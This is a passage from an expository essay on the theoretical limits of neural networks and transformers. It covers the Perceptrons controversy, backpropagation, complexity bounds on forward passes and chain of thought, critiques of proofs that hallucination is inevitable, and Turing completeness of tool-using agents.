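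Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, puts more weight on institutions than on the mathematics. On his account, the official reading was that neural networks could make no further progress and that AI had to abandon them. He attributes that reading's success to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules and was establishing itself as the legitimate approach. Specialists read the same proofs in different ways. Olazaran (1993) had earlier described the training of multilayer networks as the field's "reverse salient", a historian's term for the lagging part of a technology that holds back the rest. These explanations are compatible, because a field that couldn't train multilayer networks would have struggled anyway, and supporters of a rival approach had reasons to treat the struggle as final.

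### How backpropagation changed the case

The perceptron's learning rule compares the output with the correct answer and shifts the weights accordingly. This doesn't work for a hidden unit, because the training data contain no correct answer for that unit. Threshold units make the problem worse because their output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which direction would be better.

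Rumelhart and colleagues replaced both the unit and the rule. Their unit's output is o = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its weighted total, so the output rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run an input forward through the network and record every unit's output.
2. Give each output unit an error signal, (t − o) · o(1 − o), where t is the correct answer.
3. For each hidden unit, take the error signals of the units it feeds into, multiply each by the connecting weight, and add them up. Multiply the sum by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o) to get its error signal.
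4. Change each weight in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to, times the output of the unit it comes from.

For example, suppose the output should have been higher and its error signal is 0.1. A hidden unit with output 0.5 feeds into it with weight −2. The hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2 × 0.1) = −0.05. The negative sign means the hidden unit should have been less active, because it was pulling the output down. This backward pass, which gives backpropagation its name, takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

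Backpropagation reduces the error a little at a time and can get stuck at a local minimum, a setting where every small change increases the error though a better setting exists elsewhere. It therefore did not provide the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had mentioned. Rumelhart and colleagues had not proved that getting stuck would be rare, but their simulations made them optimistic. According to cybertronai's *XOR*, they reported that training on XOR took about 558 sweeps through the four cases and got stuck in about two of several hundred runs. They concluded that the pessimism about training multilayer networks had been misplaced.

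They were not the first to train a network with several layers. They acknowledge that David Parker and Yann LeCun independently developed similar methods in 1985. *Historical Context and Timeline*, from the same course as the notes on the parity theorem, lists a layer-by-layer method by Ivakhnenko and Lapa from 1965 and a 1967 proposal by Shun'ichi Amari to train multilayer networks by gradient descent, the general approach behind backpropagation. Few people in the West knew of Amari's work until much later. So at least two ways to train deeper networks were already in print when *Perceptrons* called the extension sterile.

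### The reply of 1988

In the expanded edition, Minsky and Papert maintained that little of significance had changed since 1969. They expected networks trained by gradient descent to fail on large problems because of local minima, enormous weights and slow learning. Papert suggested that the new theories "might be built on quicksand", since the demonstrations were all toy problems and nobody had shown that performance would hold up at a realistic size. He gave the example of a network that needed 2,232 training examples to learn XOR, or 558 passes through the four input cases, and asked whether it was more impressive that the network learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He wanted a theory of which tasks a network learns quickly and which it doesn't.

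He also argued that hardware did not explain the revival, because the influential demonstrations all ran on small computers and could have run in 1970. If he was right, that strengthens the case that the main thing missing was the training method.

The prediction about scale failed. Backpropagation now trains language models with billions of weights or more. But it was reasonable to ask for a theory of which tasks are learnable, and training still sometimes fails to find solutions that exist, as with the embedding models that fail on LIMIT.

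In 1969 the case against deeper networks involved two components, the single layer and the training method. The single layer's limits were proved, but adding a hidden unit was enough to get around the XOR limit. Minsky and Papert had no proof that a good training method for deeper networks was impossible; they just didn't know of one. The pessimism about deeper networks depended on this gap, and it no longer held once researchers replaced the training method. Anyone who makes a similar argument today should say which other components they assume will stay the same.

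The limit proved in the parity theorem still applies to modern networks, as it did to Rosenblatt's. If a network produces its output by comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and no feature depends on every input point, it can't compute parity, no matter how many layers compute those features or how the network is trained. Networks with this kind of output that do compute parity have at least one feature that depends on every point.

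## Does a limit on one layer or one forward pass bound a language model?

The best-known limit of a single transformer layer disappears in a model with two layers. Many limits of a single forward pass also disappear once the model can write down intermediate results and read them back. For a model that can do this, the open questions are mostly how much text it must write for a given task and whether training teaches it to use that text well.

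### One layer

The composition theorem in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* is about questions such as "Who is the mother of John's mother?" The prompt gives the mothers of n people in one list ("John's mother is Helen") and the mothers of n women in another ("Helen's mother is Eve"). If g maps each person in the first list to their mother, and f does the same for the second list, the answer is f(g(John)).

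An attention layer contains H units called heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over all the tokens in the prompt, with weights that depend on the token it is working on. The result is a list of d numbers with p bits each. Peng and colleagues proved that one layer can't answer every such question at the word "John" if

H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where the logarithm has base 2. If the right side is larger by R bits, the layer's error rate over random lists is at least R/(3n log n).

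The proof involves three imaginary people. Faye has list f, Grace has list g, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

1. A weighted average is one total divided by another. Faye's tokens contribute to both totals separately from Grace's, so for each head Faye can send Xavier her share, which is d numbers for the upper total and one for the lower. That makes H(d + 1)p bits.
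2. Grace sends her share too. Xavier adds everything up, divides, and completes the layer's computation. So if the layer can answer the question, these three people can as well.
3. But Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to cover every woman on her list. There are n^n possible lists, and it takes n log n bits to tell them all apart.
4. If she sends fewer bits, two different lists produce the same message. They disagree about at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, Xavier gets the answer wrong for one of the lists.

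This is a bottleneck, like the card scanner that reports only red or black. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 heads per layer, with d = 128 and p = 16, so one layer passes on 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. The theorem therefore applies when each list has at least 5,335 entries. With 10,000 entries, n log n is about 132,900, and the layer must get at least 17% of the questions wrong.

A second layer gets around this obstacle, because the first layer can fetch "Helen" to the position of "John" and the second can then use "Helen" to fetch "Eve". Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't hold for more than one layer, though they suspect that deeper models share the weakness. They also point out that the theorem applies to an even simpler task. If a prompt lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", a single layer that has to answer at the last token fails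 in the same way, because the weights there don't depend on the name. Ordinary language models answer such questions easily, so a single layer is much weaker than a whole model.

### A fixed stack of layers

Chen, Peng and Wu extended the argument to deeper models in December 2024. As Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, states their theorem, a transformer with L layers can't carry out a certain chain of L compositions in one pass if

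Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but the condition holds only for absurdly long prompts. For a model with the same heads as Llama 3.1 8B but only two layers, the prompt would need about 10^1,233 tokens. For the 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, Kurtulush calculates a number of tokens that itself has more than 10^34 digits. The theorem proves that every fixed stack has a limit, but it can't explain why a real model fails on a real prompt.

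The most cited limit on a forward pass is that it can solve only problems in TC0. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and the depth (the length of the longest path from input to output) stays fixed. The proof translates each layer into a small circuit. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026), a survey, lists this result for transformers that compute with about log n bits of precision on n tokens. With a fixed number of bits, the class shrinks to AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates.

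To show that a forward pass can't do a task, one must also show that the task lies outside the class. For TC0, that is mostly an open problem. Nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Such proofs do exist for AC0, and the standard example is parity, the problem from *Perceptrons*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with fixed precision therefore can't compute parity for every input length. A transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can compute it, so the result depends on how one models rounding.

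| What a single pass can't do | Type of transformer | Unproved conjecture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compose two functions when H(d + 1)p < n log n | One layer | None |
| Compose L functions when Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)) | L layers | None |
| Solve any problem outside TC0 | Fixed depth, about log n bits | None |
| Compute parity for every length | Fixed depth, fixed precision | None |
| Track five objects through any number of swaps | Fixed depth, about log n bits | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
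| Decide whether a route exists on any map of one-way streets | Fixed depth, about log n bits | LOGSPACE ≠ NL |

NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows like log n. LOGSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows like log n, and NL is the same class for a computer that may also make lucky guesses. Most complexity theorists believe both conjectures.

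### Tracking cups through swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row with a ball under A, and someone keeps swapping two of them. Where is the ball at the end? The first four swaps might look like this:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | C B D A E | 4 |
| 2 and 5 | C E D A B | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | A E D C B | 1 |

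A 32-layer model that has to answer in a single pass could handle one swap per layer, but it would run out of layers after 32 swaps. Merging the swaps in pairs is much faster. The first two swaps together move the cup in position 1 to position 4, the one in 3 to 1, and the one in 4 to 3. The last two together exchange 2 with 5 and 1 with 4. Merged, these two results take the cup in position 1 to 4 and then back to 1. All the pairs can merge at the same time, and each round halves the number of moves left, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds.

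Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, can perform any task on n symbols that a finite-state controller can. The cup task is one of these, because five cups have only 120 possible arrangements. So 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, 45 layers for 1,024, and 80 layers for 262,144. (The paper gives 107 swaps for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80, because it leaves out the rounding.) If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers can handle every number of swaps, but for an 80-layer model this would matter only in a very long game.

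Merrill and Sabharwal also studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times and use more repetitions for longer inputs. With about log n repetitions, a single set of weights can track the cups for any number of swaps. It can also solve the one-way-street problem (directed graph connectivity). Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that an ordinary 80-layer model could solve that problem for up to 2.1 billion locations, and they call such limits "practically unbounded". But their construction adds n³ blank tokens to the prompt, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 locations and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion.

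They also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. The best six-layer models managed about 23 rearrangements by their fitted line, and the best 24-layer models about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. For this task, training found solutions nearly as efficient as the ones in the proof.

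A model that can write down intermediate rows doesn't need the pairwise merging or the extra layers. At each step, it reads the last row it wrote and the next swap, then writes the new row. The computation per step is the same after ten swaps as after 10,000, but the text grows with the number of swaps, and each row is another chance to make a mistake.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five objects, with and without written steps. Without them, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. With them, even models with few layers solved the task. Because the written steps also gave those models more information during training, Li and colleagues trained another group to predict the intermediate results without reading them back. That group did far worse, which suggests that the improvement came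 from reading the results back.

### How much text buys how much power

How much a chain of thought can add depends on its length. The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) with later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta list.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
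| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
| About n | Every task a finite-state controller can do, and at most what a computer can do in roughly n² steps |
| About n² | Also directed graph connectivity |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds little computational power because the tokens can form so few texts. For an input of length 1,000, log n is about 10, and ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written, which makes the circuit wider but hardly any deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal first proved that log n tokens keep a transformer within LOGSPACE, and Li and colleagues then tightened the limit to TC0.

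With more tokens, the text can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, a forward pass adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then retrieves the symbol last written there. The model can't erase earlier tokens, but it doesn't need to, because only the latest symbol at each position matters.

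Li and colleagues use a different construction, in which a model can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate's output. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the earlier text, and the rest of the layer computes the output. A fixed number of layers is enough for a circuit of any depth, because the first layer of each pass can read every token already written. This works even with fixed precision, but the model needs a different set of weights for each input length.

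The 2023 construction assumes an idealized form of attention, which averages only over the tokens with the highest scores, and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, can also simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write.

The gain from writing tokens depends partly on the same conjectures as the limits. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can provably solve every problem in P, but if TC0 equaled P, which almost nobody expects, a single pass could do so too.

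### What remains of the limit

Writing tokens takes time and money, and some problems require a great many tokens. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. A problem that takes a Turing machine n⁶ steps therefore needs at least about n³ tokens, which is around a billion for an input of length 1,000. Such problems exist in P, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Real models can also attend to only a limited amount of text at once, though an agent can store more outside the model.

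Lower bounds for particular tasks are harder to prove. Peng and colleagues showed that a single layer needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) written tokens to compose a function with itself many times. Their proof uses a chain with about that many links, so the bound is roughly one token per link. With the constant from the proof and the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the bound stays below one token until the list has about 655 million entries. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) systematically derived lower bounds on the written tokens needed for various algorithmic problems. Those results are for hard attention, in which a head uses only its top-scoring tokens.

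On some tasks, writing out intermediate steps doesn't help. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, proved that a transformer with fixed precision needs a number of weights roughly proportional to N to memorize N arbitrary questions and answers, with or without a chain of thought. This makes sense because answers that follow no rule, like the numbers in a phone book, can't be worked out step by step. Yu and colleagues also treat all reasoning as memorizing a set of examples, which seems too strong. The cup task has a simple rule, and a model that applies it doesn't need more weights for every new series of swaps. They do say that their result doesn't conflict with the earlier proofs about known algorithms.

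#### What training finds

All the positive results above show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Multiplication, which GPT-4 often got wrong in 2023, shows how large this gap can be. Peng and colleagues suggest that the complexity results do much to explain such failures. But multiplying two numbers is in TC0, as Li and colleagues note, so the TC0 limit doesn't rule it out.

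Experiments reported in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (January 2025) also point to training. After Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, it did very well on new problems of the sizes it had seen, including three digits by three and two by four, but got only 2% right on four digits by three. Tom Goldstein and colleagues improved addition by changing the input encoding rather than the architecture. They added information about each digit's position, and a transformer trained on 20-digit numbers could then add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the change.

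#### The 2026 experiments on serial depth

Kurtulush tested whether problems with more steps are harder to solve without writing out the steps. He gave three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, up to 800 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. Each model answered every question once directly, usually with a limit of 32 tokens, and once with a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens.

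On two mathematics benchmarks, writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. On two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, it raised accuracy by at most 4.6 points. The results of Qwen-2.5-32B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, show the effect of the number of steps:

| Calculations needed | Problems | Correct, direct answer | Correct, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
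| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row contains only 14 problems, but the large drop between the second and third rows is based on hundreds. Memorized answers don't seem to explain the difference between the two conditions. When Kurtulush used versions of the problems with new names and numbers, the gain from writing was still between 60 and 65 points.

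The experiment supports a practical limit on what these models can work out without writing down steps, but it doesn't test the theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which applies only to impossibly long prompts. Kurtulush acknowledges this, and also that his design can't separate the benefit of writing steps down from the benefit of more computation. He labels the mathematics benchmarks "P-complete", a term for the hardest problems in P, but the term applies to families of problems that can grow without limit, and GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps.

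The code results are harder to interpret. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, a chain of thought raised Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy by 23 points but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's by 29, and Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. His breakdown of the results by depth also contains an error, because it shows no group above 28.6% for the 32B model's direct answers, although their overall score is 62.2%.

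The study is a single-author preprint, and the models are several generations old. But its main finding agrees with Sprague and colleagues' 2025 review of more than 100 papers, which found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

### How the theorems reached the public

Many readers first learned of these theorems from the Quanta article. It describes the first one carefully, saying that the proof covers a single layer, that modern models have scores of layers, and that the practical implications weren't clear. But it quotes Peng comparing the size of the problem with the "total number of parameters" in the layer. The theorem is about how many bits the heads can pass on, so adding weights elsewhere in the layer wouldn't help.

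The article is less careful about the multilayer theorem, concluding that "some compositional problems will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". The theorem shows this only for a single pass and for prompts far longer than any that could exist. A model that writes down each intermediate result can solve the same composition problem, and Chen, Peng and Wu present this advantage as a consequence of their own theorem.

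The article does discuss chain of thought, reporting a proof by Haotian Ye and colleagues that written steps let transformers solve a wider class of problems, along with Ye's warning that real models may not reach that potential. It then dismisses the technique as more sophisticated pattern matching, which none of these theorems shows. Its broader claim, that one can always find a compositional task too complex for a given system, is true of every machine with finite time and memory, so it gives no reason to replace transformers in particular. The article still raises the possibility of replacing them, although it also reports that some state-space models, a rival design, have similar limitations.

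## Do a model's limits bind an agent with tools and memory?

*Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) claims to prove that language models, and agents built on them, can't do tasks above a certain complexity. The paper drew little notice until January 2026, when Wired and then Futurism covered it. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, told Wired that "there is no way they can be reliable". The proof doesn't work for agents, and even for a model alone it establishes much less than the theorem states.

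### Counting operations

Attention relates every token to every other, so a prompt of N tokens takes about N²·d operations, where d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Sikka and Sikka argue that the model can't correctly do a task that needs more steps than this.

They state in Theorem 1 that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity O(n³) or higher, with n < N, then "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". For the proof, they cite the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which guarantees that computers can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in about n².

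But N²·d is the cost of reading the prompt once, and the model runs again for every token it writes. On the authors' own setup, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, or about 6.4 billion per token. If it then writes 1,000 tokens, it performs about 6.4 × 10^12 more, nearly 60 times the cost of the prompt. The total therefore depends on how much the model may write, and Theorem 1 leaves that out. (N²·d is also far too low for short prompts. This model has d = 3,072, which gives fewer than a million operations for 17 tokens. Sikka and Sikka drop a second term, N·d², for multiplying by the weights, and that term accounts for nearly all of the measured total.)

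In their theorem, Sikka and Sikka also confuse the size of the task with the length of the prompt. One of their examples is multiplying two square n-by-n matrices. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, so two 100-by-100 matrices need a million. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 numbers. If each takes at least one token, N² is at least 4 × 10^8, so the task is well below the limit even before multiplying by d. The same is true at every size, because N² is at least 4n⁴. Sikka and Sikka expect multiplication to fail once the matrices have more rows and columns than the model has tokens in its vocabulary, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3.2. Two matrices of that size have about 33 billion entries and would not fit in the context windows that the paper mentions, which hold about a million tokens.

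In other examples, Sikka and Sikka count the steps of a slow method even though a faster one exists.

| Task | Steps by the paper's method | Steps by a faster method |
|---|---|---|
| List every string of 50 zeros and ones | about 10^15 | none exists |
| Count those strings | about 10^15, by listing them | 49 doublings |
| Check that a route through 20 cities is the shortest | about 6 × 10^16, by comparing all routes | about 4 × 10^8, with the Held–Karp algorithm of 1962 |

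The first row shows a real limit, but it applies to every computer. In the third row, the faster method still takes exponential time, so it also becomes impractical on large enough maps. Sikka and Sikka use the route example to argue that one agent can't check another's work, but an agent that can run Held–Karp can check a 20-city route.

The counts show only that the paper's reason for calling these tasks impossible is a bad one. A model with enough operations may still get the tasks wrong, because most of the operations in a forward pass do nothing for the task at hand. The theorem is also hard to test, because Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task properly.

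A weaker claim is true. A model with a maximum response length can perform only a limited number of operations in one response, and anyone can describe a task that needs more. Sikka and Sikka suggest giving the model such a task. A laptop that has to answer within a second is limited in the same way.

#### Reasoning models and agents

Sikka and Sikka don't believe that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, escape the limit. They present this as an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each pass still has the same complexity, while a single step of the task may need more. But people can break a large step into smaller ones, and the chain-of-thought theorems show that any computation can be done in steps small enough for one pass. Their better reason is that the budget of reasoning tokens is far smaller than many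 tasks require, and they cite Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as an example. This is a practical limit that changes whenever a provider raises the budget.

The paper extends the limit from models to agents by arguing that people give agents tasks of higher complexity than N²·d, and "consequently" agents based on language models can't do them. This linking premise is false for any agent that can run code. If the two matrices are in files, the agent can write a line of Python, a few dozen tokens long, that loads and multiplies them, and the interpreter does the million multiplications.

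Sikka and Sikka come close to conceding this. In their discussion, they describe the work as about individual models and write that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They also cite Marvin Minsky, coauthor of *Perceptrons*, for the view that intelligence can emerge from pieces that aren't intelligent. Vishal Sikka went further in the Wired interview, quoted by Futurism, saying that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". If he is right, the theorem shouldn't include the words "or an LLM-based agent".

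### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, have a much sounder proof, but it isn't really about language models. They imagine a function f that gives the one correct answer to every possible question. A model learns from examples of f, and it hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. For any model, they construct an f that it can't learn:

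1. Put all possible questions in a list.
2. Ask the untrained model the first question, and define the correct answer as anything other than what it replies.
3. Train the model on that question and its correct answer. Then ask it the second question, and again define the correct answer as something else.
4. Continue down the list. After every number of examples, the model gets the next question wrong.

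The function f is computable, because a program can run the model and change its reply. A stronger version of the construction makes the model wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof applies to every program that learns from examples and always gives an answer, including any that might replace language models, because it doesn't depend on transformers, next-token prediction or text from the internet. Turing's theorem about the halting problem is general in the same way.

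The proof also has little to do with the errors that people complain about. It defines the correct answers from the model's own outputs, so that the two differ. Nothing shows that the correct answers in geography or tax law depend on a model's outputs in this way. Xu and colleagues give a more natural-looking example, in which the model has to learn an ordering, such as a ranking of songs, but the proof still chooses the ordering to make that particular model fail. They also conclude that language models can't be used to make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the existence of a function f that the model gets wrong, because f might have nothing to do with the decision.

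Xu and colleagues call their main theorem "inapplicable" to models with outside knowledge or tools, because these provide information about f that isn't in the training examples. This is right for a database that contains the answers, but it seems too generous for a calculator, which they also mention. A model with a calculator is still one computable program, and the calculator adds no information about f, so the same construction applies to the two together. As in Liu's theorem, only a tool that supplies missing information removes the limit.

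*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, proves a limit on pretrained models that is closer to practice. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be worked out from other facts. A model is calibrated if, roughly, its probabilities match how often things are true. If no single fact is too probable, a calibrated pretrained model makes up arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. The proof gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear several times. It covers models straight after pretraining, and Kalai and Vempala suggest later training as a remedy. An agent that looks up the birthday needn't be bound by this limit either.

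#### Saying "I don't know"

A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that once it answers any unfamiliar question, some ground-truth function f makes that answer wrong. In September 2025, Adam Kalai and other OpenAI researchers rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable. According to Futurism, they accepted that accuracy will never reach 100% but pointed out that models "can abstain when uncertain".

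Those two statements are compatible because accuracy and hallucination are different measures. If a system answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and says "I don't know" to the others, its accuracy is 60% and it hasn't hallucinated. Futurism objects that popular chatbots rarely do this, probably because it would make them less impressive. That is a fair complaint about the products, but it doesn't show that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. When an agent abstains, a person must finish the task or it stays undone.

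### What memory adds to a transformer

A kind of system is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, one can build a system of that kind that gives the same output on every input for which the machine stops. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that can write a chain of thought, requiring one fixed transformer to handle inputs of every length. They proved that these transformers are not Turing complete under several sets of conditions, and that agents built from transformers are Turing complete.

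In the simplest negative result, Qiao and colleagues prove that no transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits can correctly answer all the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. The sums all have different answers, but as they get longer, some attention weights become so small that they round to zero, and the numbers that encode each token's position begin to repeat.

Unlimited precision doesn't help if the transformer must also be confident, meaning that the score of every token it writes must beat the runner-up's by at least some fixed margin c. The proof depends on how attention dilutes information. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token of an n-token text, other than the last, changes the scores for the next token by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer. The rest of the argument is short:

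1. Take a very long arithmetic problem and a copy that differs in one digit and has a different answer.
2. To answer both correctly, the transformer must at some point write different tokens for the two problems. Until then, the two texts differ only in that digit.
3. At that point the scores for the two texts are almost identical. One token can't lead by c in the first text while a different token leads by c in the second.

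How long an input must be to count as "very long" depends on the constant, which can be enormous. For example, if the scores inside an attention head range from −10 to 10, the head can still put 99.8% of its weight on one token out of a million. The theorem therefore doesn't explain errors on a page of arithmetic.

A further theorem drops the margin and shows that training produces a suitable transformer with probability zero. It assumes that the weights come from a continuous distribution and that only a slowly growing number of chains of thought are acceptable for each input. Qiao and colleagues call the first assumption clearly reasonable, but real weights have a fixed number of bits, so their distribution is never continuous. The theorem also concerns correctness on inputs of every length, which nobody needs from a real model.

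These results seem to contradict the earlier proofs that transformers with a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues explain that most of those proofs work only up to a given input length, so longer inputs may require a different transformer. Li and colleagues' circuit construction needs new weights for each length, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs more precision as the text grows. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a fixed transformer with unlimited precision is Turing complete if it needn't be confident and no other conditions apply.

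#### The agent construction

The agent in their positive theorem works as follows:

1. The memory starts with the input.
2. A transformer reads the memory and decides whether the work is finished. If so, a tool extracts the answer.
3. If not, another tool picks out what the next step needs, and a second transformer computes that step.
4. A tool writes the result into the memory, and the agent returns to step 2.

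Each round reproduces one step of the Turing machine. The transformers can have fixed precision and a fixed number of layers, and one transformer can do both jobs if its prompt specifies which one. The tools are simple programs that don't depend on the Turing machine. The whole system is Turing complete even though its parts aren't, so the linking premise is false here.

But the theorem requires very little of the transformer. The second transformer only has to look up what the machine does in a given state when it reads a given symbol. An ordinary table could do that, so the system is essentially the finite-state controller with a tape again. The theorem also requires unlimited memory, which no real agent has, although a disk holds far more than a context window.

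Qiao and colleagues ran a small experiment with 1,300 arithmetic expressions containing between 1 and 30 operators. A model either worked out the whole expression in one response or acted as an agent, which chose one operator at a time, calculated the result, and had a tool write it back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic. With 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better or worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

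### What Turing completeness leaves out

The agent version of GLM4.5-air still got about 17% of the expressions wrong. The design is Turing complete, but the theorem assumes that the model does its small job correctly every time. Of the agent's 216 failures, 66 were arithmetic errors, 60 came from doing the operations in the wrong order, and 90 were outputs that were in the wrong format or ran past the length limit. The loop removed most of the mathematical errors but led to more format and length failures than the 11 that occurred when the model answered in one response.

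Turing completeness also doesn't measure the resources a computation uses. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and counts what the harness uses for calls, memory and checking. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and each step needs only the result of the one before. A harness that sends the model only that result sends 1,000 results. One that resends the whole history at every step can do the same computations with the same model, but it sends about 500,000.

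How an agent can access its memory also affects how many steps a task takes. For example, a table might hold 10,000 entries in random order, each giving the number of the next one to read. An agent that can jump straight to any entry follows 100 of these links with 100 reads. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent needs at least about 11,700 moves on average if it must move along the table one entry at a time and reads only the entries that the links lead to. Too little storage can also force an agent to repeat calculations. For one standard pattern of calculations, the number of model calls grows with the square of the problem's size when storage is fixed, but only in proportion to the size when storage grows at the same rate.

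An agent can make fewer calls to the model by having it do many steps at once. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra on chains of mathematics problems, the model read much less text but was less reliable. A proof that some agent can do a task doesn't show how to make this trade-off.

A model may use a tool badly. In *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026), GPT-4o-mini looked up values in a store of 500 items, ten to a page. It typically read 21 pages when they were in random order and one when it had an index. When the pages were sorted but had no index, it again read 21, although repeatedly halving the range would have found the right page in at most six reads. GPT-5.4 did search by halving, but it still needed about five times as many reads as with an index.

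The index failed when the items were encyclopedia entries on familiar topics. The model skipped the lookup and answered from its training, using a huge number of tokens. Mainen recommends having language models build an index and ordinary software search it.

Like the chain-of-thought theorems, these constructions don't show whether training would find the right weights. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on permutation puzzles, which require a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement into another. An ordinary search program solves them in under a tenth of a second. The models solved between 17% and 42% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and between 76% and 94% with tools. Extra training on solutions of optimal length improved the results without tools by only 0.9 percentage points.

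Guo and colleagues take this as support for a limit in the architecture, but the support is weak because another training method might work where this one failed. Their own capacity estimate is evidence against such a limit. They calculate that attention in GPT-4o could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, while 16 objects have only about 2^44 arrangements. They accept that total capacity isn't the limiting factor and instead blame a gradual loss of attention to earlier steps. Whatever the cause, an agent that passes the puzzle to the search program gets most of the answers right.

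### The dispute over credit

People who agree on results like these still disagree about which part of the system is responsible for them. A skeptic can say that the search program solved the permutation puzzles and the model only passed them to it.

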